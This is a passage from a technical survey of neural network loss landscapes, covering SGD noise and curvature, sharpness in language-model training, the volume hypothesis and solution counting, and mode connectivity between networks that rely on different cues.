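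To measure the force along a path, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks at points along it and trained them with a modified SGD. After every 15 ordinary steps, the method moved the network back to the nearest point on the path. Moving it back after every step would have removed the effect, which builds up from fluctuations over several steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from the ends took longer. Near the end, they moved to a higher loss, which means the noise outweighed the gradient there.

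Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the return faster, as the theory predicts. Learning rates were compared using the number of steps multiplied by η, so longer steps alone do not explain the faster return. The return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Momentum and Adam both strengthened the effect.

The weakest part of the argument is the choice of path. AutoNEB selects paths for low loss and ignores curvature, so it could easily miss a flatter route. In the two-unit network, the curvature is 4 everywhere on the zero-loss path (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t). If we gradually double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones on the way to the midpoint, then undo this on the way to the end, the loss stays at zero but the curvature rises to 8.5 at the midpoint. A researcher who found only the second path would see a barrier that the first one avoids. Di Carlo and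 colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that curvature rises similarly along straight lines between networks with shared early training, but those lines aren't chosen for flatness either.

The experiment is also limited because it used a projection to confine SGD to one path. Without the projection, SGD left the path. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the force along that path, but not whether an unconfined network would return to the same solution or could reach the other one by a different route. Di Carlo and colleagues infer from the confined runs that a crossing is extremely unlikely.

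They also measured curvature between copies of a ResNet-20 that shared an initial period of training and then trained separately. As the shared period grew longer, the loss barrier on the straight line between them disappeared first, while the rise in curvature persisted for later splits. This suggests that the loss determines the general region early in training and that curvature has more influence on the final position within it.

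### Language-model pretraining

Language models never reach zero loss, so their gradients and batch noise do not vanish. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss, mainly in models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. Sharpness was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. In small networks trained with gradient descent, by contrast, sharpness usually rises early in training.

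The early peak helps explain why developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, a practice called warmup. When Zhou and colleagues shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled for a while, and higher learning rates caused larger spikes. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range of peak rates.

Later in training, batch size made the main difference. After 20,480 steps, models trained with small batches had wider basins, meaning the loss rose more slowly along a random straight line from the solution. Models trained with large batches had a lower loss, but some of that reduction must come from additional data. Because all runs had the same number of steps, the model with the largest batches (7.8 million tokens) had seen about 160 billion tokens, and the one with the smallest (0.49 million) only about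 10 billion.

Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for the long-run probability of finding SGD in each basin of attraction. It favors the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) log det H,

where L is the loss at the minimum, H is the Hessian there and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to η/B. The second term is again ½T ln g, extended to many directions. Suppose basin A has a loss 0.01 lower than basin B, but its log det H is 20 higher. Then B is more likely when τ is above 0.001, and A is more likely below that.

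The formula predicts that lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch should have similar effects, and experiments support this. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and doing both by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Only dividing the learning rate by 4, with the batch size unchanged, gave a clearly different curve.

This agreement is better evidence that η/B matters than that SGD selects between basins. The formula, like the ellipsoid formula for basin volume, requires every Hessian eigenvalue to be positive, so it fails when there are flat directions. It also describes an equilibrium that SGD might take far too long to reach. Li and colleagues note that at low learning rates, the number of steps needed to jump between separate basins should grow exponentially with 1/η. The observed changes in width could instead come from gradual movement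 within one connected low-loss region.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Caporali and colleagues measured how the choice of optimizer affects sharpness when GPT-2 trains further on Wikipedia text. Before fine-tuning, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,475 and the validation loss was 3.73. The table gives averages over three runs:

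| Optimizer | Sharpness after 50 steps | Sharpness after 400 steps | Final validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, a standard adaptive optimizer | 1,302 | 486 | 3.18 |
| Gradient descent with steps of fixed length | 1,819 | 1,977 | 3.46 |
| Curvature-adapted steps | 732 | 27 | 3.28 |

The flattest solution therefore did not have the lowest loss. Curvature-adapted steps were also sensitive to a cap on their length. With a looser cap, one of three runs moved away from the pretrained weights and became sharper. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, 500 curvature-adapted steps lowered the sharpness well below what Adam alone reached. Sharpness stayed lower than with Adam alone during 2,500 further steps with Adam, but the final perplexity was about 1% higher.

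In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) map the normalized failure rate on benchmarks, rather than the loss, for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This rate changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Along most random directions, the benchmark score stayed constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B on a safety benchmark, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the score unchanged when every weight received noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a distance of more than 800 in parameter space. Along the worst direction they could find, all abilities collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

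We would expect this contrast from a Hessian with a few large eigenvalues, because a random step has almost no component along any particular one of their eigenvectors. Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official further-trained version looked much like a random one. Training on a general instruction dataset gave a narrower basin. After ten steps on harmful examples, the model's safety score fell quickly along the direction of the update, while its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

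The flat floor depends on the all-or-nothing scoring. On benchmarks based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers, the landscape was smooth, without a distinct edge. A model can become less confident in an answer long before the answer changes. These basins therefore show how far the weights can move before measured abilities fail. Keeping those abilities is a much looser condition than staying near the minimum of the training loss.

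## Is training more likely to end in a basin because it is large?

SGD noise can push a network toward the wider parts of the valley it is already in, but why training ends in one valley rather than another is a separate question. One proposed answer is that it ends where the volume is largest. According to the volume hypothesis, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more volume than those that generalize badly. Almost any method that reaches a low training loss would then be likely to find a good solution. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) made an early version of this claim, that random starting weights already lie in the basins of good minima with overwhelming probability.

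The ordinary volume of a region can be infinite, so researchers often measure its size as the probability that weights drawn at random from a fixed distribution fall inside it.

### Three kinds of volume

Studies of the hypothesis measure different things:

- **Function volume** is the probability that random weights compute one particular function.
- **Local volume** is the size of the region around one solution in which the loss or the outputs barely change.
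- **Total volume at a given test accuracy** covers all the settings that fit the training data and reach that accuracy, whatever functions they compute.

A function can have a large function volume but small local volumes. Suppose one function fits the training data and generalizes well, and its volume of 100 is split into 1,000 separate regions of 0.1 each. Another 10,000 functions fit the data but generalize badly, and each has a single region of volume 1. The good function has the largest function volume but the smallest local volumes, and a network chosen at random from all these regions generalizes badly about 99% of the time.

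In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define the hypothesis by total volume and note that others, including Fan and colleagues, use the volume of individual basins. Fan and colleagues' finding that accurate solutions had small basins in the landscape of a small dataset therefore does not refute the total-volume version.

### Random weights and simple functions

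Even in the two-parameter network abx, random parameters produce some functions more often than others. If we draw a and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the slope ab is within 0.01 of zero 5.6% of the time, but within 0.01 of 1 or −1 only 0.005% of the time. The two ranges of possible slopes have the same total length. Their probabilities differ because the product is small if either factor is small, but close to 1 or −1 only if both factors are.

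Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one true-or-false output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in random networks, whereas if all functions were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different ones. The frequencies fitted a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). By this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because no sample could contain the rarer functions.

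The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a theorem that limits the probability of a function f to at most 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description and a and b are constants. Any bias in a network must respect this limit, but the theorem does not prove that a network is biased. A bias toward simple functions gives no advantage on complicated targets, and the same network generalized poorly when the target function was random.

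Simple functions can each have high probability without dominating the total volume, because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. If the probability of each function fell by less than half per bit, complex functions would together outweigh simple ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that the bias toward simplicity exactly counteracts this growth. They could vary the bias because random networks pass from an orderly regime to a chaotic one as their settings change. According to Pakman and colleagues, moving toward the chaotic regime weakened the bias and harmed generalization.

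### From random weights to trained ones

To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error almost uniformly. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the expected error ε on new data after training on d examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2d/δ)) / (d − 1),

where P is the probability that random weights fit all the training data. If every function with two possible outputs were equally likely, P would be 2^(−d), and the bound would allow an error of about 50%, no better than guessing. If P were e^(−1000) for 10,000 examples, the bound with δ = 0.05 would be about 10%. So the bound is useful only if random weights are much more likely than random functions to fit the data.

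*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested the assumption by training networks many times to zero training error and estimating how often SGD found each function. It compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which is each fitting function's share of the volume. The two correlated strongly, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of the bias toward functions that generalize. But a correlation across many orders of magnitude can hide large differences. If SGD finds a function ten times as often as its volume predicts, its point barely moves on a plot covering that range, but the typical outcome of training may change a lot. Pakman and colleagues also note that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width.

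### When random solutions provably generalize

With enough training data, good networks can make up most of the networks that fit the data, even if they are extremely rare in parameter space. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits n random training examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. Suppose that networks computing the right function fill a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of parameter space. With 1,000 examples, networks that fit the data despite being wrong this often could fill an expected fraction of up to about 10⁻⁴⁶, far more than the correct networks. With 3,000 examples, their expected fraction is at most 10⁻¹³⁷, far less than the correct networks' share, which is still 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

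Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this reasoning into a theorem for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the target function. A larger network of width W and depth D can contain the small one in many ways. Exact copies would have zero volume when weights are continuous, so they also show that each weight can vary within a small interval without changing the outputs much. A randomly chosen large network that fits n examples then has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants, logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights.

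The guarantee weakens when some labels are wrong. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong and the network must fit them, the error bound is roughly Wq even with plenty of data. At a width of 1,000, the bound is useless if 1% of the labels are wrong.

The theorem for clean labels is also consistent with random solutions getting worse as the network widens, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in one setting they do. The task is matrix factorization, in which a network represents a partly known matrix as a product of other matrices to fill in the missing entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix, a network with one hidden unit produces entries of the form aᵢbⱼ. If the top row is 1 and 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6. With two or more hidden units, the last entry could be any number. In a very wide network with random weights, the four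 entries are almost independent, so the three known entries carry almost no information about the fourth.

In this setting, random sampling provably does worse than gradient descent when the network is wide compared with its depth. Greater depth improves the random solutions. The volume hypothesis therefore cannot hold for all overparameterized networks, and whether it holds may depend on width and depth in complicated ways.

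### Guess and check

The most direct experiment is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this method Guess and Check. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept a network only if it classified every training image correctly. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, and the data were 2 to 32 images from two classes. The method cannot handle many more images, because a random two-class function fits 32 images only about once in four billion tries.

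The network could fit all the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so solutions that generalize badly existed. Yet the networks found at random by Guess and Check were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by SGD with the same normalized training loss. Comparing networks at equal loss favors Guess and Check, which mostly finds solutions with a higher loss. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better if they did not separate the networks by loss.

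*Neural Redshift* (2024) traced the success of random sampling to the architecture. The result held when squared loss replaced cross-entropy, but disappeared when an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions replaced the usual one. Ordinary networks still have bad low-loss solutions, but random weights seldom produce them.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network. Its outputs are then also large, so once all the training images are classified correctly, the loss and gradient are tiny and SGD almost stops. The table gives the average test accuracy of 2,000 LeNets for each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

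| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change which class the network chooses.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The results were similar to those of SGD from standard starting weights. The networks that SGD tends to reach therefore fill only a small part of the zero-error region, at least with so few images.

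Widening the network improved SGD's results but left those of Guess and Check mostly unchanged. Random weights were also just as likely to fit the data as before. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that wider networks have more volume in good solutions, but that conclusion depended on how they normalized the loss. When Peleg and Hein instead used a normalization based on how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs, accuracy at a fixed loss fell with width.

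Adding layers made Guess and Check less accurate, while SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with enough data. Matrix factorization showed the opposite result, which is another reason not to generalize from these small tests.

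### Counting solutions with methods from physics

Physicists have methods for estimating how many states a system has at each energy, even when the numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. The same methods can estimate the parameter volume at each training loss and test accuracy, and the logarithm of this volume is the entropy. An early study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that networks in the highest-entropy state had much higher test accuracy than typically trained ones.

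*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in several tasks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common test performance among low-loss networks was often as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, or better. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage in tasks with grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. It compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. The optimizer can trap the network in a solution that generalizes badly, even though better solutions fill more volume.

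These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of training data might explain the difference, and tested this with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. A random function would fit 600 images only once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries, so they could not use Guess and Check. They instead used networks in which every weight is 1 or −1. The base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks.

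They counted the networks with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which divides them into cells by training and test accuracy and keeps an estimate g of how many networks each cell contains. The estimates all start equal.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or always if this is above 1. The search therefore favors cells that seem to contain few networks.
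3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor f, which makes later visits less likely.
4. Once the search has visited all the cells about equally often, replace f with its square root and start a new round.

If the search accepted every change regardless of g, it would spend most of its time in the cells with the most networks. It visits all cells equally often only when g offsets this imbalance, so g ends up proportional to the true number of networks in each cell. Pakman and colleagues ran several searches in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy. With 600 images, each experiment took 304 to 645 hours.

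They then looked at networks that classified every training image correctly. The test accuracies of these networks were so concentrated around the most common value that a network chosen at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this typical accuracy for the base model on MNIST with the results of gradient training. Full-batch training uses all the training images at every step.

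| Training images | Typical fitting network | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead over the typical network shrank from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deeper and a wider model, and with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. SGD's lead, in percentage points, was:

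| Data and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 images, then grew slightly in three of them between 300 and 600. These increases are small compared with the variation between SGD runs. For the wider models, the lead at 600 images was still 10 to 12 points with either SGD or full-batch training.

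Part of the shrinkage is also expected because both accuracies approach 100%. For the base model on MNIST, the ratio of the typical network's error rate to that of full-batch gradient descent rose from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600. For SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Whether the optimizer's advantage shrinks with more data therefore depends on the measure and the training method.

Width, as well as the amount of data, may help explain the earlier disagreement. The advantage that Yang and colleagues found was weaker in wider networks, whereas in Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 300 and 600 images, SGD kept its largest lead in the wider models.

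Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues trained them with a form of gradient descent that updates continuous copies of the weights and computes the outputs from the signs of those copies. This form of SGD could have different biases from SGD on ordinary continuous weights.

### Estimating the volume around one network

Nobody can yet count all the solutions for larger networks, but researchers can estimate the volume around one of them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose measure the region in which a network's predictions stay almost the same. In each direction, the region ends where the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions first reaches 0.01. They weight the region by the distribution of starting weights to get the probability that randomly chosen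 starting weights fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability to be one in 10^(360,000,000).

The simple version of the method resembles the one Fan and colleagues used for basins. It averages rⁿ over random directions, where r is the distance to the boundary and n is the number of parameters. This average is correct in theory, but in practice almost every sample gives a result that is far too low. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's radii. A random direction has about equal components along the short and long axes, so it reaches the boundary at a distance of only about 1.4. An estimate from typical directions is therefore too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹. The missing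 volume lies in directions close to the long axes, which a random sample almost never includes.

The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the probability that it is at least 10¹⁰⁰ times too large is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The simple method therefore gives a reliable lower bound.

Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To identify the flatter directions, they use the running average of each parameter's squared gradient that the optimizer Adam already keeps. This method gave much higher estimates for an image network with 3.4 million parameters, but how close they are to the true volume is still unknown.

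They used the method to compare an ordinary network with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its CIFAR-10 training data but badly on a separate set of "poison" images. By the end of training, the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller local volume by both the simple and the improved method. But its volume had been larger for much of training, and fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the poison images and on ordinary validation images diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and that a network that has learned less needs less precise weights. A large volume is therefore a sign of good generalization only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

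This supports the idea that solutions that generalize badly can take up less volume. It does not show that ordinary training avoids them for that reason, because the researchers changed the training objective to produce the bad solution. The volume around two individual solutions also does not determine the total volume of good and bad ones.

### Volume and the optimizer

Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with an equation. For two regions A and B that both have low training loss,

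log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B].

The probability P that training ends in a region is the region's volume times its density, which is the probability per unit of volume. Log P is therefore the sum of a volume term and a density term. In the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the density term is zero. Scherlis and Belrose consider this form likely false and prefer a weaker one, in which the density term can be nonzero but the volume term is larger.

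Peleg and Hein's results contradict even the weaker version for very small training sets. If A contains the networks as accurate as those SGD usually finds, A has less volume than the rest of the zero-error region. Training still usually ends in A, so the density term must outweigh the volume term. The same applies to the binary networks with 600 images. SGD's lead there is only 7 points, but the number of solutions falls so quickly away from the peak that SGD's solutions are a tiny minority.

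Volume explains more of the accuracy itself. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. With 600 MNIST images, the typical fitting network of the base model scores 65 points above that and SGD about 72 points above, so random sampling would achieve about 90% of SGD's improvement over guessing. With 30 images, it would achieve 40%. That share of generalization does not require the optimizer to favor some fitting networks over others. Consistent with this, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image network with 13 optimizers, two of which did not use gradients, and found that every resulting network generalized far better than a linear model.

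The rest, including the benefit of width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, comes from the optimizer. Full-batch gradient descent did even better than SGD on MNIST in Pakman and colleagues' comparison, so the optimizer's contribution does not depend on the noise in SGD.

Even where volume accounts for the result, the explanation is incomplete. Pakman and colleagues argue that explaining good generalization by the large volume of solutions that generalize well is close to a tautology. Which solutions are good also depends on the test data, because the same training set can be consistent with different targets. In Pakman and colleagues' view, the architecture's bias toward simple functions is more basic, and it leads to large volumes of good solutions when the target is simple.

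A more direct test would measure the size of a trained behavior's basin of attraction, which is the volume of starting weights that lead to that behavior. Measured under the distribution used to initialize the network, this volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating it from how small changes in the starting weights affect the trained weights.

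## Do networks in the same basin use the same algorithm?

By definition, all networks on the zero-loss set produce the right outputs on the training data, but they can disagree on other inputs. Even two networks that agree on every possible input may compute their outputs through different steps in their hidden units.

Suppose each training photograph has a background x₁ and a shape x₂, both always equal to the label, 1 or −1. The network abx₁ + cdx₂, used earlier as an example of a symmetry that holds only on the data, then has zero loss whenever ab + cd = 1. It outputs the background when (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the shape when (a, b, c, d) = (0, 0, 1, 1). These two networks agree on all the training photographs but give opposite answers when an object appears against the wrong background.

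Networks that agree on all inputs can still differ internally. For positive x₁ and x₂, the networks ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) both output the larger of the two numbers. The first computes how far x₂ exceeds x₁, and the second how far x₁ exceeds x₂. Reordering and rescaling the first network's hidden units cannot turn them into the second's, so the two networks are in different shared-computation basins.

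Most experiments on this question compare how networks behave on unusual inputs. These comparisons can show that two networks compute different functions, but not that they compute the same function in different ways.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define a network's mechanism by the changes to its input that do not affect its performance. They treat each image as the product of independent attributes, such as background and shape. An intervention changes only one attribute, and a network is invariant to it if randomizing that attribute does not raise the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. In the example above, one network is invariant to shape and the other to background, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

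To control the attributes exactly, Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, the position of a box of 3 × 3 pixels gives away the class.
- In CIFAR-100, the box's color and position together give away the class.
- In a dataset called Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 photograph comes joined to a picture of clothing, and the type of clothing gives away the photograph's class.

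Networks readily learn such cues because the cues are simpler than the objects in the photographs. Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on images with cues and others on images without them. They then tested the networks on images with the correct cue, no cue, or a random cue, and on random images with the correct cue.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" tests three kinds of paths between cue-reliant and cue-free networks: a straight line, a straight line after reordering the hidden units by activation matching, and a Bézier curve like those Garipov and colleagues trained. Only the curves kept performance high on the kind of data used to find them. But networks at different points along a curve responded differently to the random cues and random images, so the mechanism changed along the curve.

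The same thing happens in the two-attribute network. The first half of the earlier path (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), with t going from 0 to π/2, leads from the background network to the shape network, and the training loss stays at zero throughout. If we randomize the background, however, the average loss falls from 2 at the start to 1/2 at t = π/4 and 0 at the end.

The failure of the straight lines is harder to interpret, because the barrier between a cue-reliant and a cue-free ResNet-18 could be partly due to imperfect matching rather than the cue. Jordan and colleagues report that ResNet-18 networks trained independently on ordinary CIFAR-10 images still have a barrier of about 15 percentage points between them after matching.

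### A gap in the general proof

Lubana and colleagues also state that with enough surplus parameters, a continuous low-loss path, which may be curved, joins any two solutions, whatever their mechanisms. Their proof uses the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues that one surplus unit in every hidden layer is enough to connect the solutions.

But that theorem starts from a single solution and its reorderings, so all the solutions it connects compute the same function and therefore share a mechanism. Şimşek and colleagues rule out other solutions only for data that cover the whole input space. Such data would include objects against the wrong background, so a network that relied on the background would no longer have zero loss.

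The claim can be repaired with Nguyen's theorem, which covers fully connected networks with two first-layer units per training example. The theorem holds however many different functions fit the data, so it applies both to networks that rely on the cue and to networks that don't. It doesn't cover the networks that Lubana and colleagues trained, which were convolutional and far narrower, so the evidence for paths between those is experimental.

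### What fine-tuning changed

Lubana and colleagues also compared networks with fine-tuned copies of themselves. Each copy starts with its units in the same order as the original's, which largely avoids the alignment problem. They trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned copies for another 100 passes on images without cues.

At low and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks on images with cues, and both relied on the cue similarly. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network did not rely on the cue. A barrier also appeared at every learning rate if the original network had been trained only on images with the cue. Such a network had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning had to produce a new mechanism.

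High learning rates have a cost, because they destroy much of what the network learned before. Lubana and colleagues therefore proposed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier. It needs a small set of clean images, meaning images without cues, and minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. the ordinary loss on the clean images
2. a penalty that pushes the loss on images with cues toward 1 around the middle of the line between the new network and the original
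3. a penalty on the difference, for each class, between the average activations in the last hidden layer with and without cues

They compared it with other methods, using 2,500 clean images. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had the cue. A network that ignored the cue would have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where only the cue indicates the class.

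| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

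After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks classified clean images well but still followed the cue whenever it was present. Testing only on clean images would have missed this. Connectivity-based fine-tuning removed nearly all reliance on the cue and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. A network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5% accuracy, so connectivity-based fine-tuning also preserved useful features from the earlier training.

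The method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images had the cue, the fine-tuned network still reached 46.0% accuracy on random images with the correct cue, compared with 28.5% on images without one.

Lubana and colleagues also removed the penalties one at a time. Without the barrier penalty, the CIFAR-10 network in the table's setting reached 69.3% accuracy with random cues, so matching the activations was enough to remove most of the reliance. Matching them was not enough on CIFAR-100, where the corresponding network scored 81.6% on random images with the correct cue. Without the activation penalty, the Dominoes network stopped following the cue, but its accuracy fell from 74.2% without a cue to 40.4% with the correct one, and about as far with random cues. Forcing a barrier can therefore change a network's mechanism without producing the one researchers want.

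### Clusters of fine-tuned language models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found a similar pattern, without artificial cues, in copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The seed set the order of the training data and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of the final layer.

In one task, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. It can often get the answer right by checking whether the sentences use the same words. To detect this shortcut, the researchers used a diagnostic dataset, HANS, with pairs of sentences that share their words but have different meanings. For example, "The doctor paid the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer paid the doctor," but a model that only compares words would predict that it does.

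The researchers measured the loss at evenly spaced points on the line between each pair of models. They defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any part of that line, then used an algorithm to group models with small gaps between them. They did the same for QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The diagnostic test for QQP uses questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA uses sentences from different linguistics papers.

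| Task and measure | Models | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, ordinary test (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, shared-word test (accuracy) | 100 | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary test (F1 score) | 100 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, rearranged words (F1 score) | 100 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary test (correlation) | 48 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources (correlation) | 48 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

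The MNLI result is the strongest. The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on the shared-word test. These models did better on another test, in which the second sentence is a complete grammatical phrase taken from the first. The researchers conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger cluster uses grammatical structure. Cluster membership predicted performance on the shared-word test much better than sharpness did.

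But models in both clusters often use the shortcut. A model that always predicted that the second sentence follows would score 0% on the shared-word test, and models in the larger cluster still scored only about 30%. The difference between the clusters is also one of degree, since models in the larger cluster that were closer to the boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller one.

The other tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and ordinary test performance was more closely related to the barriers. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model.

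Longer training did not merge the clusters on QQP. Some models near the boundary moved toward the larger cluster, but models near the center of either cluster moved further in. Differences in the order of the hidden units do not seem to explain the barriers, since the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues found no better order than the existing one. Distance is a simpler explanation, because models in different clusters were further apart in parameter space, and grouping models by distance alone predicted their behavior very well. The barriers may therefore add little information beyond distance, although they grew with distance at different rates within and between clusters.

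### Does a barrier imply different mechanisms?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture removes the barrier between them.

This does not hold for all possible solutions. The two networks that output the larger of two positive numbers agree on every such input, so they have the same invariances. Even with the better ordering of their hidden units, the network halfway between them outputs 2.5 instead of 3 for the input (1, 3). Rescaling the units cannot make the output correct everywhere on the line between the two networks, because both units are active for this input in one network and only one is active in the other. If the output stayed at 3 while both units were active, it would start to rise as soon as one switched off.

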